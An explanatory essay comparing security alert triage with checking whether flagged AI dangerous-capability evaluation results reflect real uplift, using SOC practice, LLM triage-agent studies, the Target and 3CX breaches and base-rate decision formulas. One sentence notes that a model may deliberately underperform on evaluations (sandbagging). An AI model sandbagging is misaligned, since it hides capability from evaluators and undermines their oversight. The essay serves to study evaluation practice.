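# Confirming that a flagged AI risk is real before escalating: lessons from security alert triage

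## Alerts, evaluation results and the decision to escalate

An alert is an automatic notice from a security tool that something on a machine or network may be an attack. In alert triage, computer-security staff sort alerts into those they can close, those they should investigate and those they should escalate to people who can order a costly response. Many alerts are harmless, so analysts validate an alert before escalating it, which means taking a second, closer look at whether the threat is real.

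Companies that build AI models now face a similar choice. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and some of the results are worrying. A worrying result may mean that the model would help a person cause serious harm, but it may also mean that the test was easy or that the model repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. Acting on the result takes time and money, but ignoring it could be far worse, so someone has to decide how much to check it before acting.

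### From alert to incident team

Thousands of organisations run a security operations centre (SOC) or pay an outside firm to run one. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a US not-for-profit research company, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. SOC staff feed records of logins, emails and network traffic into software, which raises an alert when activity matches a known malicious pattern or differs from what is normal.

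An alert alone does not establish that an incident has occurred. The current guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident actually or imminently endangers information or a system, or violates law or security policy. Staff declare an incident only when adverse events meet criteria the organisation has set in advance, and only after allowing for known false positives.

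Suppose a tool reports that an accountant's laptop has contacted a server with a bad reputation. Rapid7's *What Is Alert Triage in Cybersecurity?*, a security vendor's explainer, describes what usually happens next. The alert enters a central queue, where a level 1 analyst looks at what triggered it, what kind of machine is involved and whether it has a harmless explanation. The analyst then checks context such as the user's history, the machine's importance and recent intelligence about attackers. After judging urgency and likely impact, the analyst closes the alert, records it for follow-up or escalates it. A level 2 analyst takes the harder cases and compares them with other alerts and older activity.

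According to *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023), first-tier analysts are typically junior and pass on the alerts for which they cannot rule out an attack. This low threshold does little harm because the alerts go next to a more experienced analyst. Incident handlers later verify that an incident has occurred and estimate how bad it is. Only then might the organisation's leaders order something drastic, such as shutting down a critical service. Nelson and colleagues reserve "escalation" for adding resources or time and call the involvement of senior management "elevation", but in everyday usage "escalate" covers both.

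Security staff also receive reports of software flaws that nobody has used in an attack yet. They want to know whether each flaw is exploitable, meaning that an attacker could use it in practice to cause harm. They can often find out by attacking a copy of the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for running suspect files or attacks and observing what happens.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation tests

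A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, sorts current practice into three types:

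- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. It takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill that experts think stands between a would-be attacker and success, for instance the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, sometimes longer.
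- A threat simulation plays out a large part of an attack with harmless stand-ins. Novices might attempt a sequence of laboratory steps, some with the model and some without.

As in triage, developers tend to move down that list when a less demanding test fails to rule out a risk, although the types of test overlap and can run in parallel.

Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the use of tools, prompts, training and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. Many models refuse dangerous requests, and testers can mistake a refusal for inability. Some developers therefore keep less restricted versions for testing only, reasoning that a motivated user could remove many of the restrictions anyway.

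Several developers have published policies that set out how they will respond to the results of these tests. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which such a policy requires stronger safeguards. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Some policies prescribe particular safeguards at that point, while others call for a new assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach the capability threshold. A flagged result is one that crosses a preset warning threshold like this or that worries the testers for another reason.

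After a flagged result, developers often conclude that they cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models could assist novices in developing biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The junior analyst's wording is almost the same, but in a SOC it leads to a second look, whereas these developers responded by adding safeguards.

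### Why a score is not uplift

What the thresholds are meant to track is uplift: how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose writing it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it).

If 10% of novices complete a task using ordinary web search and 20% complete it with the model, U is 2. If nobody could complete it without the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a signal for the highest level of scrutiny. The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the starting rate. U is 5 whether success rises from one in a million to five in a million or from 10% to 50%.

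A benchmark score measures what the model does by itself, so it provides neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, doesn't provide them either. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize these exercises for stopping as soon as the harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a person could use it, and for rarely including a comparison with web search.

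An evaluation result also leaves out what a user would need beyond the model to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, holds that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, but a user without centrifuges still cannot carry it out. A state programme that already has engineers and factories could get much more from the same explanation.

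A model can score highly on an evaluation without giving its users material uplift, as an Amazon study shows. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Some used an unreleased model and others had only the internet, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain, so all four domains exceeded the preset threshold of 10%. For material uplift, Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant gain over the internet-only plans of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped revise one. Only the radiological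 domain met this requirement. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model was below the thresholds when the test was repeated.

Someone relying on the expert ratings alone would have escalated four findings, but the controlled comparison confirmed only one. This is a good argument for validation, though it does not show that the other three domains are free of risk. The study applied the Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for making many comparisons at once, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it can hide real risks. In the chemical domain, the model did improve the operational side of plans that participants were revising, but not by enough to be statistically significant after the correction.

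### The two practices side by side

| | Security alert triage | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag | An alert from a detection tool, or a report of a software flaw | A test result that crosses a warning line or worries the testers |
| What "real" means | Someone is attacking or has attacked; the flaw is exploitable | The model gives real uplift towards severe harm |
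| What validation consists of | Checking logs, related alerts and the machine's behaviour; trial runs in a sandbox | Better elicitation, expert review, trials with and without the model, simulations with safe stand-ins |
| Who decides | Analysts, then incident handlers; leaders for drastic steps | Senior decision-makers at the developer, on the testers' evidence |
| Cost of a false alarm | Analysts' time and attention, needless disruption | A delayed release, needless limits on users, ground lost to competitors |
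| Cost of a miss | An intruder who goes on unnoticed; weeks or months of recovery | A widely available model that helps someone cause mass harm |

The row on what "real" means compares two different kinds of claim. An alert is about something that has already happened, and the logs may well contain the answer, whereas uplift is about what some unknown person could do later. In that respect, a flagged result is more like a reported software flaw than an alert, because calling a flaw "exploitable" is also a claim about what an attacker could do.

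### Three questions under one flag

"Is it real?" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about a flagged result are often answering different ones.

An evaluation score can overstate or understate what a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can optimise for any task precise enough for a benchmark, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. A low score may be misleading because the testers gave the model poor tools, or because the model refused the task or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

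*Does the capability exist?* A test can measure one task accurately and still be a poor guide to the broader ability it is meant to represent. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" contests, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system. These contests test only limited aspects of a real attack. A negative result also goes out of date, since a model that fails with today's tools may succeed with next year's.

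Whether a model raises the chance of real-world harm with safeguards in place depends on who the user is, what that person could already do, which physical obstacles remain, and whether the developer's filters and monitoring hold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often leave unclear whether they refer to the model's raw capability or to capability combined with circumstances such as the attacker's expertise. It also objects to the common practice of comparing a new model with earlier AI models, because small increases in risk from one model to the next can add up.

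The same distinctions are easier to draw in security triage. A tool may correctly record an attempt to exploit a program that the targeted server does not run. The attack is real, but the server is in no danger, so the analyst can close the alert. An AI developer who reasons the same way ("the model could help, but our filters would stop it") has answered the question about harm but not the one about capability. The capability remains if the filters fail or someone steals the model.

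### Where the analogy may fail

Nobody has shown that what works in a security operations center (SOC) also works for AI evaluation. The analogy needs testing, and three differences between the two settings weaken it most.

One difference is that security operations centres (SOCs) handle far more cases than AI developers do. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey that a security software vendor paid for. The average organisation surveyed had seven people to manage 4,330 alerts a day, and they investigated 37% of them. That comes to about 230 investigations per person per day, or about two minutes each over an eight-hour shift if people did them all by hand. Analysts have to work quickly at this volume, but closing 1,600 alerts a day also lets them find out which detection rules misfire and retune them. They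 learn less about what they miss, because nobody looks at the remaining alerts. An AI developer has only a few flagged results per model and can spend days or weeks on each, but it lacks a long record of past cases from which to work out how often its tests are wrong.

Missing a real AI risk could also do more harm than missing a security breach. A bad breach can stop a factory or a hospital, and recovery is slow, but someone usually owns the damaged systems and can repair them. Most scenarios in the Amazon study involved at least 100 casualties. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want uplift studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and the Frontier Model Forum says that developers may err on the side of testing too many models further. False alarms have drawbacks too, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*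 notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

Evaluators also cannot always reproduce the harm safely. A security analyst who doubts that a flaw is exploitable can attack a copy of the system, and testers of cyber skills can similarly give the model a practice network to break into. But no one may build a biological weapon to test whether a model's instructions work. Gupta and colleagues call this limit irreducible. No one carried out any of the plans in their study, so the feasibility grades are experts' projections. Evaluators in such fields use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that resemble the dangerous one, but performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task.

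## How security teams check whether an alert is real

Security analysts can usually examine the suspicious file itself, or a working copy of the flawed program, and see what it does, so they seldom need a stand-in for the threat. Their checks still go wrong, often because the analyst lacks some ordinary fact about the organisation or because someone treats a search that found nothing as proof that there was nothing to find.

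### One suspicious attachment

Suppose a payroll clerk opens a spreadsheet that arrived by email as an invoice. The spreadsheet starts a second program on the clerk's laptop, and the security software raises an alert. Malicious documents often do this, but so do some legitimate spreadsheets with macros, small built-in programs that finance departments use to automate their work.

The alert reaches an analyst through the SOC's SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers alerts and logs from across the organisation. The analyst first checks the context, such as whether the company buys anything from the sender, whether the clerk has opened similar files before, and whether those files started the same program. Many SOCs keep a "playbook" that sets out the steps for each kind of alert, but a playbook can't supply local knowledge. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi,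 Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, whose stories show that the deciding fact can be mundane. One analyst spent time on heavy traffic from a customer to an unfamiliar company before finding out that the customer had just bought that company. Another team saw a flood of unusual network traffic, then learned that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

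Next, the analyst searches the logs around the time of the alert. If the second program contacted an unknown server a minute later, or if ten colleagues received the same file, an attack is more likely. If the search returns nothing, the analyst must consider whether the logs would have shown an attack. Firms that monitor other companies' networks often receive only some of the logs, and encryption can hide the content needed to confirm or rule out an attack.

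The analyst can also compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that is practically unique to it, and look it up on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. If the hash matches known malware, the file is almost certainly that malware. If there is no match, the file may still be malware that none of the engines recognised.

If doubt remains, the analyst opens the spreadsheet in a sandbox set up to resemble the clerk's laptop. The sandbox records which programs the file starts, which files and settings it changes and which servers it tries to reach. If the spreadsheet downloads a hidden program and starts collecting passwords, it is malicious. An uneventful run is weaker evidence, since some malware delays its activity or stays inactive when it detects a sandbox.

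Even if the spreadsheet is malicious, the attack may have failed, for instance because the laptop blocked the second program before it could do anything. In that case the analyst might delete the email from other inboxes and close the alert. If the program did run, the analyst escalates and passes on the sandbox record and log entries so that the incident team does not have to start again. If the macro is the finance department's own, the analyst closes the alert, records why, and may adjust the rule that raised it.

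Whether an analyst closes or escalates an alert also depends on who would be blamed for a mistake. An engineer at an outside monitoring firm told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to raise an alert with the customer, so they raise many to be safe. An analyst at an in-house SOC can ask a manager sitting nearby.

### One reported flaw

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a software library (a ready-made component) that an online shop uses to resize customers' photos. An attacker could use a specially crafted image to run commands on the shop's server. As far as anyone knows, nobody has attacked the shop yet, so its security team has to judge what an attacker could do.

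The team first checks whether the vulnerable code is present. This can be hard to establish because the library may be buried inside another product, and only some versions may have the flaw. If the code is present, the team checks whether an attacker can reach it. Perhaps the shop accepts photos only from its own staff, or uses only a part of the library that the flaw does not affect. Either would make the alert less urgent, although the next software update could make the flaw reachable.

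The team can then try to reproduce the flaw on a copy of the shop in a sandbox, using a test image that does something harmless. If the test works, the flaw is exploitable in that configuration. If it fails, the flaw may still be exploitable, because the testers may have used the wrong settings or be less skilled than an attacker. Security teams have judged flaws unexploitable for such reasons and later had to reverse that judgment.

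No organisation can do all this for every flaw, since researchers and software makers publish tens of thousands a year. Security teams therefore also use outside evidence, the most direct being that someone is already using the flaw in attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to SecurityWeek, CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number (the standard public identifier), reliable evidence of exploitation in real attacks, and a clear remedy, such as an update. A published demonstration that an attack would work is not enough. Some entries have no publicly available report of an attack, but CISA told SecurityWeek that every flaw in the catalogue has been exploited in real attacks.

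If the photo library's flaw is in the KEV catalogue, the shop can mostly skip asking whether anyone can exploit it and focus on whether its own server is exposed. The shop learns less if the flaw isn't listed, because CISA waits for evidence of exploitation, so the first victims get no warning from the catalogue. CISA also requires a clear remedy, which can keep out a flaw that nobody can yet fix.

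The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) covers the much larger number of flaws without confirmed attacks. Every day, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, uses a statistical model trained on past exploitation to estimate the probability that someone will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. A score of 0.6 for the photo library would be a good reason to look at it this week. But the score covers exploitation anywhere in the world and doesn't account for whether the shop has the vulnerable code on a public server, or has it at all. Confirmed exploitation overrides the score, because a forecast adds little once the event has happened.

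SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed, is a decision tree and produces an action instead of a number. In CISA's version, the user answers four questions:

- Is there no known exploit, a public demonstration, or active exploitation?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the affected software?
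- How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and public well-being?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes, ranging from "Track", which means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, to "Act", which means involving leadership and fixing it as soon as possible. For example, a flaw ends in "Act" if attackers are already exploiting it, can automate the attack, and can use it to take total control of an essential system. The tree helps two analysts who reach different outcomes find the question they disagree on, though it isn't meant to measure risk precisely.

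US federal agencies now follow rules of this kind. In June, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that ranks fixes by whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate its exploitation and how much damage they could then do. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by their CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. None of the four criteria requires an agency to reproduce the attack on its own systems. Agencies have so many flaws to handle that they rely on evidence from elsewhere instead. For the most serious flaws, they must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix, because installing an update rarely removes an intruder who is already inside. They can search their logs for this, as in ordinary alert triage.

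### What analysts count as a false alarm

The 99% in the title of the Alahmadi study comes from one lead analyst, who told the interviewers that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure a false alarm rate, although people often quote the title as if they had. They also surveyed 20 SOC staff, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in every 200, which would put their false alarm rates at 99% and 75%. The researchers recruited the interviewees and the survey respondents through their own contacts, and most of the SOCs in the interviews were British, so the answers show what some analysts experience but can't support an industry average.

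Alahmadi and colleagues found that "false positive" covers two different things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security-related event that did not take place. In what one interviewee called a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what its rule describes, but the activity has a legitimate cause, as with the payroll clerk's macro. They conclude that most of the supposed 99% are benign triggers, so the figure is a poor guide to the tools' accuracy.

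The two are hard to tell apart in practice. One customer sold what the analyst took to be fold-down tables, and every sale set off a rule that looks for "drop table", a command attackers use to delete data. The text matched the rule exactly, but the rule was a bad one. The label "benign" can also understate the risk. Another rule in the study detects outdated versions of Java with known weaknesses. Many companies accept the risk of running these versions and ignore the alerts, but the weaknesses are real.

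A similar distinction helps with flagged AI results. The Amazon study did not confirm uplift in three domains. Calling those domains false positives would suggest that the experts graded the model's instruction wrongly, when they may have answered a different question.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed a larger set of real alerts, collected over four years from the network of a working SOC. There were 115 million in all, or roughly 79,000 a day. The SOC's records contain 227 reports of true attacks over two decades, according to conference slides by Yang (2024). These figures show how rare successful attacks are, and when attacks are that rare, even an accurate tool will raise mostly false alarms. The figures can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, because they cover different periods and a single attack can set off many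 alerts. The study's title also adds a useful category, the attack attempt, in which someone really did try to break in but failed.

### AI agents as triage analysts

Several research groups have tried using AI agents, which are language models that can run searches and use other tools, to do the first check of an alert. Their tests are useful because the researchers can count both kinds of error, although they do not always report both.

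*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate agents classify an alert, gather evidence and weigh it. The system escalates if any one line of inquiry points to a threat. Wei and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 14.2% on investigations recorded at working security operations centers, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. The system was slower than the single agent, taking a median of about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds.

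The main results include an F1 score but no rate of missed threats. F1 combines precision (the share of escalated alerts that needed escalation) and recall (the share of real threats that the system escalated). CORTEX scored 0.78 out of 1 on alerts that needed action, so it could be missing anywhere from none to about 36% of them. The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues describe it as "computed on non-actionable predictions", meaning alerts that the system dismissed, but an error among those would be a missed threat rather than a false positive. Four of the seven authors work for a security vendor. The paper cites the Alahmadi study for false-positive rates "approaching 99%".

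Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured both errors. Their test, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded activity from a network under attack. An agent receives one alert, searches the logs for whatever it considers relevant, then dismisses or escalates it. The main test had 1,247 alerts from a four-day period, 225 of which belonged to the attack.

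Five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made at most three searches before deciding, did best. It missed 91 attack alerts, but its precision and recall imply that it raised only one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless ones, so it would have looked almost perfect to anyone who judged it by false alarms alone.

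The agents' transcripts help explain the missed attacks. When searches returned nothing, the agents tended to conclude that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Having an agent review its own decision did not help. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may never be checked again.

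Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, to avoid these mistakes. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it finds positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the case. On the same alerts and with the same model, it missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts, 18.4% of the total, to human analysts, and about 12 of them were harmless.

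The first agent had already found the extra attacks before the debate between the agents, mainly, it seems, because it gathered better evidence, with searches that seldom came back empty on attack alerts. The independent review that followed reduced needless escalation. The final judge overturned the first agent 31 times in the main test, each time removing a false alarm.

It is unclear how far the 3.1% can be trusted, because the main test measured little beyond the ability to recognise one sort of scanning. Two detection rules, both for failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did, although nobody could have known in advance that this filter would work on an unfamiliar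 network. Only five attack alerts came from other activity, such as an intruder gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them.

AIDA's results were more reassuring in a smaller test with a different attack, which included password cracking and data theft. It missed one of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. But its performance depends heavily on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, AIDA caught fewer than one in ten attack alerts, while with the similarly small Qwen3.5 9B it did as well as with GPT-4.1. The five simpler designs ran only on GPT-4.1, so they might do much better with a current model.

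### Target, 2013

Human teams have made the same kind of error with much worse consequences. In 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system from the security company FireEye, and it detected the thieves' malware.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and outside analyses, reconstructs the attack. Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the attackers installed software there to send stolen card data out of the network, and FireEye's system raised urgent alerts. It raised more when the attackers updated their software a few days later. The attackers began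 sending data out on 2 December and continued for about two weeks.

First-level triage appears to have worked. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alert and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target says it learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted it. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, relays an account that company investigators went back through the logs and found the alerts only after that contact.

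The Senate staff suggest that the security team may have taken the alert for a false positive, particularly if the system raised alerts often. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave a busy analyst little information. This explanation is a guess, but an alert like that calls for a second look, which would have taken little effort. Symantec's software had flagged the same server, and FireEye's had reportedly decoded the addresses where the stolen data would be sent. Target had also turned off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically, which left the response entirely to the people in Minneapolis. Alahmadi and colleagues consider that choice common, because security teams who see many false alarms don't want a tool to disrupt the business without human approval.

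### 3CX, 2023

3CX, which makes software for internet phone calls, checked antivirus alerts about its desktop app. Antivirus products detected malicious activity connected with the app from 22 March 2023, according to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, and customers asked about the warnings on 3CX's support forum. Chief executive Nick Galea later explained in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that antivirus tools flag internet phone apps quite often, so the company did not take the warnings very seriously. It uploaded the app to VirusTotal, where no antivirus engine flagged it, and "left it at that". The company repeated the check a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

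A week after the first detections, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to North Korea were behind the activity. They had inserted malicious code into the app before 3CX distributed it. Hundreds of thousands of people had probably downloaded the infected version, which carried 3CX's valid digital signature.

3CX had several clean results to weigh against the warnings about its app. Its own scan of the code before release, Apple's malware check of the Mac version and two VirusTotal scans had all found nothing. These results were weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the checks largely looked for the same thing, code that a scanner would recognise as malicious. The second VirusTotal scan was the least informative, because it could pick up anything the engines had been updated to detect in the few days since the first, but could not explain why security software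 on customers' machines was flagging the app. A short sandbox run might also have missed the malware, which stayed inactive for between one and four weeks, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*.

3CX could have asked SentinelOne, whose product was raising many of the alerts, what it had detected. A customer suggested this on the support forum. According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, the 3CX representative replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call and invited the customer to contact SentinelOne and post the findings. CrowdStrike's report came out the next day.

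## What a second check does to the odds

3CX set aside the warnings about its app after two scans found nothing. How much a clean check should reassure anyone depends on how likely the warning was to be right beforehand. Whether that is enough to dismiss the warning also depends on how bad a mistake would be. The same check, with the same error rates, can therefore be good enough to close a security alert but not to dismiss a worrying result about an AI model.

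### One check, two starting points

Let p be the share of flagged cases that are real. The check confirms a share s of the real cases, known as its sensitivity, and wrongly confirms a share f of the false ones. Of all flagged cases, then, a fraction ps are real and confirmed, and a fraction (1 − p)f are false but confirmed anyway. The chance that a confirmed case is real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

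The check fails to confirm a fraction p(1 − s) that are real and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) that are false, so the chance that an unconfirmed case is real is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 security alerts are real, and the check has s = 0.9 and f = 0.02. It confirms 90 of the real alerts and 198 of the 9,900 false ones, so analysts escalate 288. Fewer than a third of those are real, but only 10 of the 9,712 unconfirmed alerts, or about 0.1%, are real.

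Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all flagged AI results are real and that testers have an equally good check. A confirmed result then has a 98% chance of being real, but an unconfirmed one still has about a 9% chance.

Failing to confirm a case multiplies the odds that it is real by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is about a tenth here. The alert starts at 1 to 99 and ends near 1 to 970, while the AI result starts at even odds and ends near 1 to 10. The same factor therefore lowers the AI result's probability from 50% to about 9%, but the alert's only from 1% to about 0.1%. Giving both checks the same s also favors AI evaluation, because a model may refuse a task or underperform in ways that a suspicious file usually doesn't.

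### When attacks are rare, silence is cheap

The best-known version of this argument in computer security is about the tools that raise the alerts. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. If the site suffers two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, only 20 of the million records involve an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

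People who judge the detector by its accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are commit the base-rate fallacy. The detection rate has little effect on the share of alarms that are real. If the detector with the 1-in-100,000 false alarm rate catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, that share drops only from 66% to 58%. Several detectors whose published tests Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imagined site. He called his probabilities subjective, and a site with more intrusions or fewer records could tolerate a higher false alarm rate.

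Axelsson also noticed the fallacy "in reverse". When the detector raises no alarm, there is almost certainly no intrusion, however poor the detector is. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly. The reassurance comes almost entirely from the rarity of intrusions. Something similar is true of the 10,000 alerts, 99% of which were false before anyone checked them. When a flagged AI result is as likely to be real as not, all the reassurance has to come from the check.

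The contrast comes from base rates, though, rather than from anything inherent to security or AI. If a SOC had the precise detector that Axelsson wanted, 58% of its alarms would be real, and about 12% of the alarms that the illustrative check failed to confirm would still be real. Its analysts would then be in much the same position as the AI testers.

### How much remaining doubt justifies escalating

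Whether 9% is too high depends on the costs. Let q be the chance that a case is real after the check, A the cost of a needless escalation and M the cost of a miss. Escalating wastes A if the case is false, an expected cost of (1 − q)A. Closing the case costs M if it is real, an expected cost of qM. Escalation is the cheaper choice when qM is greater than (1 − q)A, which rearranges to

q > A / (A + M).

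If M is 99 times A, the line for escalating is at 1%. The unconfirmed alert, at 0.1%, falls below the line, so the analyst closes it. The unconfirmed AI result, at 9%, is well above it, so the testers should escalate. Closing the alert would remain the better choice until a miss was about 970 times as bad as a needless escalation, while closing the AI result would be better only until a miss was about 10 times as bad.

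Medicine has long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic form as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with M and H with A gives the formula above. The paper also reports that doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds often seem implausible compared with the ones they actually apply.

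*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a rule for when a medical test is worth waiting for. If the probability of disease is below a lower limit, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above an upper limit, the doctor should treat without testing. With the illustrative check and M at 99 times A, and ignoring the downsides of the check itself, the limits are about 0.02% and 9%. An alert that is 1% likely to be real falls between them, so the check is worth waiting for. An AI result that is 50% likely to be real is far above the upper limit, so no outcome of this check should stop the escalation. The check may still show what needs fixing, but waiting for it only delays the decision.

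If the SOC escalated all 10,000 alerts, the 9,900 needless escalations would cost 9,900A. Closing all of them would cost the same, since it would mean 100 misses at 99A each. Using the check to decide lowers the total to 1,188A, a saving of almost 90%. For the AI developer, using the check this way would raise costs. Escalating all 100 flagged results costs 50A, while dismissing the unconfirmed ones costs 496A, about ten times as much, with nearly all of it coming from five misses.

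Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found the same pair of limits with a detector modelled on one from a 1998 US defence research test. They assumed that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. If more than about 1 in 140 attempts to use the system are intrusions, the operator should respond to every attempt, even without an alarm. If fewer than about 1 in 15 million are intrusions, the operator should ignore the alarms. The 1998 test had 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, a rate well inside the range where it is best to respond only to alarms.

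A better check would justify dismissing the AI flag after a clean result. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong the evidence from a clean result must be, given how bad each error would be. If the odds start even and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the result must cut the odds to a hundredth. The illustrative check cuts them only to a tenth. To justify dismissal when M is 99 times A, it would have to confirm about 99% of real cases instead of 90%.

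### What nobody knows about p and M

A security team can estimate p from its record of resolved cases, but AI developers lack such a record. The Amazon study confirmed the risk in one of four flagged domains, but that is a tiny sample from a single model. p could be well under a half, because a developer who wants early warning deliberately sets a low threshold for flagging.

A precise value of p is not always necessary. If p is 25%, an unconfirmed result is still real about 3% of the time, which is above the 1% line. With the same check and costs, the decision changes only if fewer than about 9% of flagged results are real. Anyone who dismisses unconfirmed AI results on these assumptions needs evidence that at least ten in eleven flagged results are false alarms, which could be true of some tests.

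The cost of a miss is harder to estimate. Ulvila and Gaffney noted that companies are reluctant to share their costs even for ordinary intrusions, and an AI developer has to estimate the cost of mass harm that may never happen. The line also depends on the ratio of M to A, which is not obviously higher for AI. M is larger, but so is A, because a needless escalation can delay a release.

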